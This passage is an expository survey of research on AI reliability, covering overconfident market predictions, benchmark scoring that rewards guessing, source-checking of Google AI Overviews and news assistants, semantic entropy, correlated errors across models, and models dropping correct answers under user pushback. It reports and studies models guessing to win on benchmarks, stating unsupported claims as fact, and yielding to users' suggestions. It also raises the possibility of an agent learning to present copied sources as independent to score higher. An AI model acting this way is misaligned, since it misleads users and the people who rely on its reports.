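The best evidence for the contrast comes from a test in which Aggarwal told the models to classify each question as knowable or not before acting. With the full panel, they called the question unknowable in 90% of cases, and when they did, they committed to a prediction less than 1% of the time. The instruction cut commitment from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of the same length to be thorough and diligent cut it only to 47.6%, so the extra text does not explain the larger drop. The classification instruction did not measurably lower accuracy on answerable questions, whereas telling agents to report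 conflicting evidence had lowered some agents' accuracy.

The models could also read the panels. When the panel contained the answer to a question, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value, they made one error in 859 answers and never declined to answer.

These results show that the models could judge the questions correctly when asked to. But the models may have made that judgment only because they were instructed to, so the results do not show that they had also made it in the ordinary runs and then ignored it.

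Aggarwal also argues that the models' beliefs barely changed while their actions changed greatly. The average distance of their stated probabilities from 50% grew only from 4.7 points with the bare question to 7.7 with the full panel. But the prompt requested a probability only from models that chose to answer, so the comparison leaves out what the models believed when they declined. The first average appears to rest on about 31 answers and the second on about 260. In the test that varied the number of indicators, the predictive advantage the models reported rose from 2.0 to 14.1 as they saw more, which suggests that the panel did affect belief.

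The word "calibrated" in the title also overstates the result, since the stated probabilities pointed in the wrong direction. The models' classifications seemed to reflect that the question had no reliable answer more than their probabilities did.

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025), which does not rely on market questions, also found a gap between models' confidence and their actions. The gap appeared in three settings, including tool use, and neither a model's ability nor its calibration fully explained it. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) examines a different weakness, in which fabricated evidence that imitates sound reasoning changes what a model believes.

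### A request to guess

A model might have read the prompt as a request to guess. It was helping a client, and the first option was to give its "best" call. A client who supplies a page of indicators seems to want them interpreted. The models could decline, but only by stating that no analysis could reliably help, which a model might have considered false if it saw even a slight advantage in the data.

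In pilot runs, the effect disappeared when the prompt mentioned that 50 meant a coin flip or offered "unknowable" as an option. Aggarwal removed such wording because it supplied the safe answer. Users' own prompts may also supply it, so the 54% is not a rate to expect in ordinary use.

The three options were the same in every condition, so they alone cannot explain why commitment rose with the panel. But the panel may have changed how the models interpreted the request.

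The definition of commitment makes the result look more alarming than it is, because it counts an answer of 52%, which is close to admitting ignorance, the same as one of 90%. If only probabilities at least 15 points from 50% count, commitment with the full panel falls from 54.0% to 7.5%, so most of the predictions were weak. They still went further than the evidence supported, and a client who needs to buy or sell may act on the direction and ignore the number.

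### Why guessing pays

A common explanation for unwarranted answers is that developers reward them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, OpenAI and Georgia Tech, 2025) compares models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or a blank. The paper uses "hallucination" for any plausible falsehood, so its account covers bad guesses as well as invented content.

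Suppose a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess then has a higher expected score than "I don't know" whenever it has any chance of being right, even for a stranger's birthday, where a random date has a 1 in 365 chance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined score answers this way, and developers use such scores to choose between models. Search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still has the higher expected score when the search finds nothing.

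A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, the expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *k*

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k* / (1 + *k*). To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*, the examiner sets *k* / (1 + *k*) equal to *t*, which gives

*k* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) A model that is 80% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should say "I don't know". At exactly 75%, both choices have the same expected score.

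OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns below show the scoring rule applied to those results, per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score without a penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −201 |

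When wrong answers are not penalized, o4-mini scores higher than the other model despite making almost three times as many errors. With a penalty, it scores much lower than the other model, and both would have scored higher by leaving every question blank. Neither model had been told about a penalty.

The rule works only if a model's confidence is accurate. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence in its answers but gets only 60% of them right. At 80% accuracy, it would gain an average of 0.2 points per question by answering, but at 60% it loses 0.6 (0.6 − 0.4 × 3).

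In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the scoring rules for each answer. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty for errors rose, so they could respond to a stated incentive. But all four scored below zero under rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, which means they answered too often.

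In a test of a simple remedy, models answered twice and declined if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced errors but lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated a rule equivalent to a penalty of one point, the same remedy raised Gemini's average score from 0.46 to 0.55.

### Whether incentives explain the market results

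The incentive account explains why a model might be too ready to answer in general. It does not directly explain why a panel would make the model more so, because the panel changed the presentation but not the score. Aggarwal's prompt included no score, and each model's training was the same in every condition.

The simplest form of the account predicts the wrong result. A guess about the direction of a price has about a 50% chance of being right, so a model that had learned always to guess would also answer the bare question. The models did so only 6.5% of the time. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini answered every unpredictable question about cryptocurrency, sports and weather when they had a panel, but they cannot have answered every bare one, because the average across all twelve models was below 10%.

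The account is more plausible if models have learned to answer above some level of confidence. The committed answers had an average confidence of about 55% with the bare question and 58% with the full panel. If a model's threshold lay near those values, a small rise in confidence could change many of its decisions. The commitments would then reflect a low threshold and a misplaced rise in confidence rather than a gap between knowing and acting. However, in a separate test of six open-weight models, 89% of commitments came when the model reported almost no predictive advantage, which counts against this explanation.

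Models rewarded in training for answering exam questions might also have learned to answer whenever they see relevant figures, because a question that comes with a table of figures usually has an answer that depends on the table. This would link incentives to how a question is presented, but neither Aggarwal nor Kalai and colleagues tested the conjecture.

Repeating the market experiment with a stated penalty would help separate these explanations. With a penalty of 3 points, a model that is 58% confident would lose an average of 0.68 points by answering, so it should decline however much data it has. If the panel still raised commitment while stated confidence stayed well below 75%, a low threshold could not explain the increase.

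### Training a model to decline

Aggarwal also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unpredictable cases came with an impressive but useless panel. Aggarwal paired these with cases in which the panel gave the answer, so that the model could not succeed by declining to predict whenever it saw a panel.

The trained model made no prediction on any of the original 40 market questions, with or without a panel, and still answered the matching questions that could be answered from the data. It also correctly answered most answerable questions about the future, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now would ring before the hour, and declined to say what number a hidden die already showed. This suggests it had not merely learned to decline questions about the future.

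The training was less reliable when the prompt left no room for reasoning. The trained versions' accuracy on answerable questions fell from 89–99% to 46–78%. Most versions still rarely committed to a prediction on unpredictable questions, but they often chose a useless search instead of declining. One version, trained on 516 of the 540 cases, committed to a prediction on all 48 of its cryptocurrency and weather questions. Its probabilities were further from 50% on average than those of the twelve larger models.

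## Checking an answer claim by claim against its sources

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers controlled the evidence or knew the right answer. Someone using a commercial product usually has only the answer and the pages it cites, but can still check whether those pages support each claim.

### The method in four steps

1. Split the answer into single claims. Each should make sense on its own, so "it reopens in April" becomes "the footbridge reopens in April".
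2. Find the passage that the answer cites for each claim.
3. Judge whether the passage states the claim, implies it, leaves it open or contradicts it.
4. Compare the strength of the claim's wording with the strength of the passage's.

Suppose someone asks an agent about a footbridge to a railway station. The agent finds a council notice: "The footbridge closed on 3 March. It is the only step-free route to the station. We expect repairs to take about six weeks." The agent cites the notice and answers: "The footbridge closed on 3 March. Wheelchair users cannot reach the station at the moment. The bridge will reopen on 14 April."

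| Claim | What the notice does | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| The footbridge closed on 3 March. | States it | Matches the notice |
| Wheelchair users cannot reach the station at the moment. | Implies it | Hides that the agent drew this conclusion itself |
| The bridge will reopen on 14 April. | Leaves it open | Too strong, since the council only expects the work to take about six weeks |

A grader with only the labels "supported" and "unsupported" would have to put the inference about wheelchair users under one of them. The over-inference study avoided this by separating what users had said from what followed from it in one common-sense step.

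### One in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews

Google shows AI Overviews, short answers written by its Gemini model with links to sources, above its ordinary search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and received 7,583 Overviews. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split each Overview into claims and compare every claim with the text of the pages the Overview cited. This gave verdicts on 98,020 claims.

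| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader terms or by inference | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages disagree about it | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page contains it | 7.0% |

The last three labels cover 11.0% of the claims, and about 58% of the Overviews contained at least one such claim. A claim is labelled "omitted" when the sources don't contain it. In one claim labelled incorrect, an Overview said that Artemis II orbits the Moon, although a cited page explained that the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit.

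The 11% does not include inferences presented as fact. One Overview gave 10:30 p.m. as the scheduled end of the 2026 Oscars. No cited page gave an end time for that year, but one gave the end time for 2025 and another gave the ceremony's usual length. The claim was labelled "vague", which Xu and colleagues count as consistent with the sources. They also accepted support from any page the Overview cited, so a claim could pass even if its own link led to a page that didn't support it.

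The true rate could be lower than 11%. The researchers did not collect posts or videos from social media, which many Overviews cite. If those sources supported every contradicted or missing claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather claims were also hard to check, because Google displays live figures and the cited pages had often changed by the time the researchers saved them. Only 48% of claims in the climate category, which consists largely of weather searches, matched their sources. The 5.3% figure does not account for this, so the true rate could be even lower.

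Other errors by the model could hide unsupported claims. In a human check of 100 Overviews, the model had failed to extract about one fact in six, so those facts were never compared with the sources. Its verdicts were more reliable. Human graders agreed with 98 of 100, and the other two overstated how well the sources supported the claim.

The credibility of the cited sites had little to do with whether the claims matched them, so choosing more credible sources would not be enough to fix the mismatches.

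### Why a follow-up found a much higher rate

In the study by Xu and colleagues, health was the best-supported category, with 94.8% of claims supported, though it included only 74 Overviews. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) tested health questions on a larger scale in September 2026 and estimated that only 56.7% of the statements with citations were supported by a page cited for them. In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child's bumped head. The Overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

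Google may have changed the product between the two studies, but the methods also differ in ways that could explain much of the gap.

- *Questions.* Agnoli and colleagues used 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test built from realistic health conversations. These questions are longer and harder than trending searches.
- *Pages.* They compared each statement with the pages cited for that statement, whereas Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page in the Overview's list.
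- *Units.* They identified about seven statements per Overview, compared with 13 claims in the earlier study. A longer statement can fail because of one unsupported detail.
- *Grader.* They used HallOumi, a small model trained to check claims against documents. It found support for 47.1% of the cited statements. Human graders were more lenient on a sample of 100, so the researchers adjusted the estimate to 56.7%, with a margin of error from 45.3 to 68.6%.

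The lower figure also leaves out statements without any citation. Uncited factual statements made up 20.8% of all statements in the Overviews, including headings and conversational remarks. A rate of unsupported claims therefore means little without the rules for splitting, matching and grading claims, and neither 11% nor 43% is the single error rate of AI Overviews.

### Journalists as graders

A language model can check thousands of claims, but it may miss distinctions that matter to a specialist. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) relied on professional journalists instead. The study, by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, involved 22 broadcasters from 18 countries. In May and June 2025, they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", in 14 languages.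 The journalists graded 2,709 answers.

They gave each answer as a whole a rating of no issues, some issues or significant issues on each criterion.

| Criterion | Answers with significant issues |
|---|---|
| Sourcing: do the cited sources support the claims? | 31% |
| Accuracy, including direct quotes | 20% |
| Context: does a non-expert get enough to understand the answer? | 14% |
| Opinion and fact: is it clear which is which? | 6% |
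| At least one significant issue, on any criterion | 45% |

The journalists also checked whether an assistant had added value judgments to a broadcaster's reporting, and found significant issues of this kind in 6% of the answers that referred to the broadcaster's material.

Checking whether an answer separates opinion from fact catches errors that a simple search for the claim in its source would miss. Copilot told a Czech user that NATO membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". The cited page did contain this view, but it was an interview with a politician. In another answer, Copilot presented the White House's explanation of its tariffs as fact, although several economists had disputed it. In both cases, Copilot repeated a claim without saying who had made it.

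All four assistants had rates between 6 and 8% on this criterion. Individual broadcasters reported rates from 1 to 17%, which may partly reflect how strictly their journalists graded. The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and among the answers its journalists graded, the rate fell from 12% in that test to 3% in this one. The share with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The questions and product versions differed between the two rounds, so these figures measure the improvement only roughly.

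The assistants differed much more on sourcing. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, and no other assistant exceeded 24%. Gemini often credited a broadcaster without linking to anything the broadcaster had published. The test may have encouraged this, because every question began with a request to use that broadcaster's material where possible. The broadcasters also have an interest in how assistants treat their work. ChatGPT was then running on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, so the rates don't describe current products.

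Careful checking takes time. According to the journalists, working through one answer could take several hours, which few ordinary users would spend.

### What the comparison cannot catch

An answer can pass all four steps and still be wrong, because the grader compares it with the source without checking the source itself. In the BBC/EBU study, Copilot told a user worried about bird flu that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Its source, a BBC article from 2006, supported the claim but was almost 20 years old. The city's leaflet on sheds would cause the same problem. To catch such errors, a grader must also check whether the source is current and reliable on the subject.

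The comparison also can't reveal evidence that the answer never cites. Suppose the station's website announces a free minibus with a wheelchair ramp for as long as the footbridge is closed. The agent's claim that wheelchair users cannot reach the station still follows from the council's notice, but it is wrong. Rereading the notice would not reveal the error.

An answer can mislead by leaving out part of a page it cites. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the source, researchers had recorded 219 disasters but had enough information to study only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. The answer implies a share of 11%, when the share among the disasters studied was 86%. A strict grader would object to "analysed", but changing it to "recorded" would make the sentence literally true and leave almost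 the same false impression.

### A separate check for omissions

To find out what an answer left out, a grader needs a list of what a good answer must contain, made independently of the answer and its citations. A grader who built the list from the council's notice alone would leave out the minibus.

For the footbridge, someone who knows the area might write this list:

- states that the bridge is closed (5 points);
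- mentions the minibus (5 points);
- presents the reopening date as certain (minus 3 points).

The agent's answer earns 5 points and loses 3, for a score of 2 out of a possible 10. Checking each claim found only one serious fault, the reopening date. The list also shows that the answer lacks the information a wheelchair user most needs.

HealthBench includes such a list for each question, written by physicians. A list might give 7 points for explaining that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, or deduct 8 for advising a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. Agnoli and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade the Overviews against these lists, which had a median of 12 items. In an earlier sample, GPT-4.1's grades agreed with physicians' grades slightly more often than the physicians agreed with one another.

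The Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness. Even under accuracy, 89% of the points they lost were for missing content and just 11% were for stated errors. On questions that called for emergency care, where an omission would have been most dangerous, 94.9% of the Overviews referred the user with suitable urgency.

Checking against the lists also found errors that a general question missed. The grader was asked whether each Overview contained any factually incorrect information, and it found none in 93.4% of them. But for 2,065 questions, the physicians had named specific false or harmful claims to watch for, and 22.2% of the Overviews for those questions made at least one of these claims. Some of those Overviews had passed the general check.

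The completeness score warrants some caution. The physicians wrote their lists for chatbots, whose answers tend to be longer than the Overviews' average of 283 words. Not every missing item would have changed what a user did. An expert's list can also be incomplete, and writing one for every question is expensive.

Agnoli and colleagues also compared the two kinds of check on the same answers. How well the cited pages supported an Overview had essentially no relation to its score for accuracy and completeness (a correlation of 0.01, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), so neither check could replace the other. Overviews with no citations scored about as well as the rest. This may be because Gemini writes much of the answer from what it learned in training and finds pages to cite afterwards, but the study can't confirm this.

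### Training a judge to compare sources

Checking each claim against one passage also says nothing about how sources relate to each other, such as whether one copied another. Zhao and colleagues, who found unreported conflicts in the answers of Tencent's search assistant, designed a longer check that covers the question, the answer, its citations and everything the search returned. A judge asks the following questions in order:

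1. Does a central claim cite a real and relevant document?
2. Do at least two of the cited sources support it?
3. Do those sources have at least two independent origins?
4. Do the retrieved documents disagree, and if so, does the answer acknowledge it?
5. If they agree, does the answer claim no more and no less than they support? If they disagree, does it say which source holds which view?
6. If they disagree, does it weigh them by authority, date and internal consistency?

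The judge stops at the first question the answer fails, and that question's number becomes the grade. An answer that passes every question that applies gets a 7. In the garden shed example, an answer that reported the limit as "100 or 120 square feet, according to different sources" would fail at question 5 because it doesn't name the sources. An answer that named the leaflet and the amendment but gave them equal weight would fail at question 6.

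Real answers contained too few of the later failures for Zhao and colleagues to test judges on all six questions. They therefore took real questions and search results, added documents where necessary, and rewrote each answer to either pass or fail at a chosen point. Language models and human experts then checked the examples, leaving 1,160.

Existing open-weight models varied widely as judges. The best, GLM-5.3-Flash, gave exactly the right grade in 86.6% of cases, and no other exceeded 76%. The small Qwen3-4B scored 38.3%. Longer reasoning helped some models but made others worse. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, fell from 52.9% at medium reasoning effort to 41.6% at high. The researchers did not score the leading closed models because they had used three of them to build and check the examples.

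They then trained Qwen3-4B in two stages. It first learned to imitate a larger model's correct judgments and the reasoning behind them. It then practised on further examples and received a reward for each correct verdict. Its accuracy rose to 54.7% after the first stage and 83.9% after the second. It improved most at judging whether an answer attributes a disagreement to the right sources, where its F1 score rose from 0.41 to 0.98. The training and test examples used different questions but came from the same process, so part of the gain may come from learning what that process's flawed answers look like.

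The trained judge was meant to serve as a *reward model*, a model whose scores guide the training of another. Zhao and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-8B to write answers from search results that Qwen3-8B could not change. A different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded Qwen3-8B's answers to 512 questions before and after this training.

| Grade | What it means | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
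| 1–2 | Missing citation or only one supporting source | 44.5% | 4.7% |
| 3 | Sources not independent | 24.0% | 33.6% |
| 4 | Conflict not acknowledged | 12.3% | 21.5% |
| 5–6 | Poor summary, attribution or weighing | 14.3% | 30.5% |
| 7 | Passed every question | 4.9% | 9.8% |

Training raised the average grade from 2.83 to 4.19 and doubled the number of answers that passed every question. Most of the improvement came from the first two questions, which test the simplest requirements. Almost no answers failed these after training, so many more reached the later questions, but answers did not do much better on those. Before training, 39% of the answers that reached question 4 failed to acknowledge a conflict, compared with 35% after.

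Some of the remaining failures were beyond the agent's control. If every retrieved document traces back to one origin, no honest answer can score above 3, and an agent pushed to score higher might learn to present copies as independent sources. The reward also did not include factual correctness, so the higher grades do not show that more answers were right. Because the search results were fixed, this training could not teach the agent to look for missing documents, only to use the ones it had.

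## Agreement, stated confidence and readers as warning signs

Checking each claim in an answer requires the pages it cites, and checking for omissions requires an expert's list of what the answer should include. Users often have neither, so some methods rely on warning signs in the model's own behaviour, such as giving different answers when asked the same question twice.

### Asking the same model again

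A model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe a model that was asked for the target of the drug sotorasib. Given the same prompt, it sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. They call such arbitrary errors *confabulations*.

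Their method for detecting them, *semantic entropy*, has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times. The researchers usually used ten answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one.
3. Measure how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

In its simplest version, the measure is

*H* = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*

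where *p* is the share of answers in a group and the sum covers all groups. If every answer has the same meaning, *H* is 0. If ten answers have ten different meanings, it is 3.32.

Suppose someone asks a model without search about the rules for a new garden shed. The answers below are invented.

| Question | Ten answers | *H* | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How high can the shed be without a permit? | 10 feet (six times), 12 feet (three times), 8 feet (once) | 1.30 | 10 feet |
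| How large can it be without a permit? | 120 square feet (ten times) | 0 | 100 square feet |

The score flags the height, which the model mostly got right, but not the size limit, which is out of date. The homeowner would spend a few minutes checking the height, but could end up with an illegal shed if they trust the size limit.

Semantic entropy still works much better than chance on ordinary errors. Researchers usually score such methods by *AUROC*, the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, while a version that compared exact wording instead of meaning averaged 0.69.

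The method can group answers wrongly. In one example, some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998. The method treated these as different meanings and raised a false alarm. Longer texts need more preparation, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split a biography into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled answers to those questions.

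### Errors that repeat every time

Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT (2023), which also compares repeated answers, are both based on the assumption that a consistent answer is more likely to be right. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a consistent answer is wrong. They defined a *self-consistent error* as a wrong answer that a model gives again, with the same meaning, in all of 15 further samples.

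Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is no better than guessing and often worse. The low scores are almost inevitable, because an answer that never varies has an entropy of zero and no correct answer can have a lower entropy. Farquhar and colleagues warn that their method does not help when a model is systematically wrong, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception.

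Tan and colleagues also compared small and large versions of the Qwen and Llama models. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, in which the model repeats the same wrong answer, or slightly more. The models tested date from 2024, but if the trend holds for newer ones, repeated sampling will miss a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

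Repeated runs of an agent may also agree simply because they all open the same page, such as the city's leaflet.

### Asking several models

A second model might not share the first one's mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues used this difference to build a better error detector by training one classifier on the internal activations of the model that gave the answer and another on those of a second model reading the same answer. Adding the second model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. This method requires access to the second model's activations, which users of commercial products do not have.

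Other studies find much more overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched 33% of the time. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them.

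The 9.6% and 60% figures measure different things. The 9.6% figure covers every question on which Qwen erred consistently, including those Llama got right, and counts a match only if Llama made the same error in every sample. The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, and each question had only three possible wrong answers.

The most recent evidence comes from models acting as judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models decide which of two responses was better and compared their verdicts with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right in 91 to 93% of cases. But they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56.

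To express what such a correlation costs, Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges would give an equally precise average:

*n*ₑ = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*]

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* the average correlation between their errors. For the three frontier models, this gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Ten judges built from smaller open-weight models had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5. The formula concerns the precision of an average and does not predict how often a majority vote will be right.

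Taking a majority vote improved accuracy only slightly. If the three frontier models had made independent errors at the same rate, their majority would have been right about 98% of the time. It was right 93.3% of the time, hardly more often than one model alone. Adding eight other judges, five of them weaker open-weight models, brought in more independent evidence but lowered the majority's accuracy to 91.5%. These figures come from only 400 pairs of responses. Judging a pair is also a different task from answering a question, so the models' errors may be more or less correlated on other tasks.

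### When a vote does worse than one model

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without search on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than each of the four best models.

For someone who did not know which model was best, the vote was still a better choice than a model picked at random, since the models averaged about 75%. A vote among 15 models with that average would have reached about 98% if their errors had been independent. These models failed on the same questions, which removed most of the benefit.

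Manrique and colleagues report that, on average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option. Some of this agreement is expected by chance when only a few models miss a question. If two models each pick one of three wrong options at random, the most popular option gets 67% of their votes on average.

The researchers also report that on 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right, and conclude that the group "knows" the answer even when its vote is wrong. That figure is weak evidence of knowledge, because with four options per question, 15 models guessing at random would produce at least one correct answer on 98.7% of questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

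Some shared errors come from flawed questions. Some of the hardest Colombian questions depended on a document that the models had not received, and one contained an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined a test on which all 37 models were marked wrong on the same 160 questions. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and the paper attributes this kind of agreement to flaws in the test. Evaluators should also check the official answer when nearly all models disagree with it.

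### Learning when to trust the majority

A plain vote counts only how many models gave each answer. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (Kallem, 2026) describes a "consensus reasoning engine" that uses more information. It leaves the language models unchanged and uses a separate, smaller program, trained on questions with known answers, to predict which response is most likely to be right.

For each response, the program receives:

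- how closely it resembles the other responses, and whether it belongs to the largest group of similar ones;
- its length, wording and use of numbers;
- scores from a language model for the coherence and completeness of its reasoning;
- the confidence that the responding model stated, and the probability it gave to the words of its answer;
- which model wrote it, and how accurate that model was on earlier questions of the same kind.

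The program then estimates the probability that each response is correct and chooses the most probable one. It can therefore choose one model's response over a response that two models agree on, which a majority vote never does.

Kallem tested the engine with Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B on questions about arithmetic, science, everyday situations and common misconceptions. Each subject had 800 questions for developing the engine and 200 for testing it. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) tried a simpler scheme with seven older models, weighting each model's vote by its record on labelled questions in the same subject.

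| Study | Models | Plain vote | Best single model | Learned method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kallem | 3 | 52.2% | 55.6% | 60.3% |
| Nee and colleagues | 7 | 88.6% | 95.3% | 96.2% |

Both methods beat the vote by a wide margin, but part of that advantage comes from learning which model is best. Kallem's engine scored 4.6 points higher than the best single model, while the weighted vote scored less than one point higher. On questions about misconceptions that included a non-committal option, the engine chose a plausible falsehood 26.1% of the time, and the vote 36.4%.

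In a test of a closely related version, removing the information about similarity between responses lowered accuracy by 5.1 points, more than removing any other kind of information. Agreement is evidently useful when a program can learn how much weight to give it for a given kind of question.

Kallem's results need confirmation. The paper is a preprint by one author, and the three models are small. Two of the paper's examples describe the engine choosing the answer of a two-model minority, which is impossible with only three models. The engine also needs labelled questions similar to those it will be used on, and it must be retrained whenever one of the models changes. It can only choose among the answers it receives, so if all three models give the same wrong answer, it can at best assign that answer a low probability.

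### Testing stated confidence

A model's stated confidence may also be a warning sign, if it is well calibrated. In Kallem's test, answers to which the best single model assigned a probability of 80 to 90% were right only about 65% of the time. The consensus engine's answers in the same range were right about 78% of the time.

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help users find its errors. For example, a model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and states 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for the 30 wrong answers as for the 70 right ones. Evaluators therefore also test whether a model is less confident when it is wrong, which AUROC can measure.

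Tan and colleagues asked models whether their own answers were true and recorded the probability they gave to the word "True". The AUROC was 0.67 to 0.85 on errors that varied between samples and 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent errors, which the model repeated across samples. Self-assessment caught more of the repeated errors than semantic entropy did, but it was less reliable on these errors, where users most need it, than on the varying ones. A model that has learned a misconception will probably also judge an answer based on it to be true.

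Models are no more reliable when they report a specific fault in their own output. The over-inference study found this in a test where models labelled their own claims about users.

A user might instead test an answer by challenging it. Nee and colleagues measured how models respond when a user suggests a different answer. In some cases the model had been right and the suggestion wrong, and in others the reverse was true.

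| Model | Gave up a right answer after a wrong suggestion | Accepted a right suggestion after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.9% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 79.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.6% | 99.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100% | 100% |

SmolLM3-3B accepted every suggestion, so a user learns nothing when it changes its answer. GPT-4o mini rarely gave up a right answer, but it also kept most of its wrong ones, so its firmness is not a sign of correctness either. GPT-4o was best at telling good suggestions from bad ones. The user's wording can matter as much as the content. Gemma 3 4B abandoned right answers 36.5 percentage points more often when the user mentioned a disagreeing expert than when the user only expressed doubt, though neither message contained evidence. These are old or small models, and current ones may respond differently.

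### Whether readers notice

If neither agreement nor stated confidence exposes an error, the reader has to catch it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six difficult questions about films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer, and only some had access to AI advice.

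The researchers chose the questions because the model that gave the advice, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. Following advice that is mostly right is sensible, and they wanted to study reliance on AI without that justification. The experiments therefore don't measure how often AI advice is wrong. Three newer models, including GPT-5.5, were frequently right on every question but the hardest.

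The table shows how often participants declined to answer. In the last three experiments, some of them earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, with payment | AI, with payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI advice on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: replication with recorded advice | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: confidence also measured | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
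| 3: payment rule repeated at every question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Without payment, participants who had AI advice answered more questions than those who didn't, but got fewer right. Their accuracy was 9.2%, compared with 27.5% for participants without advice. The advice must therefore have led some participants to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right.

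Their confidence also rose, from an average of 29.6 out of 100 without AI to 75.9 with it, when they answered without payment in the second experiment, the only one to measure confidence. Fewer refusals would raise the average because people who decline to answer probably report low confidence, but this can explain only a small part of the increase. Even if everyone who declined had reported zero, the remaining answers without AI would have averaged only about 36.

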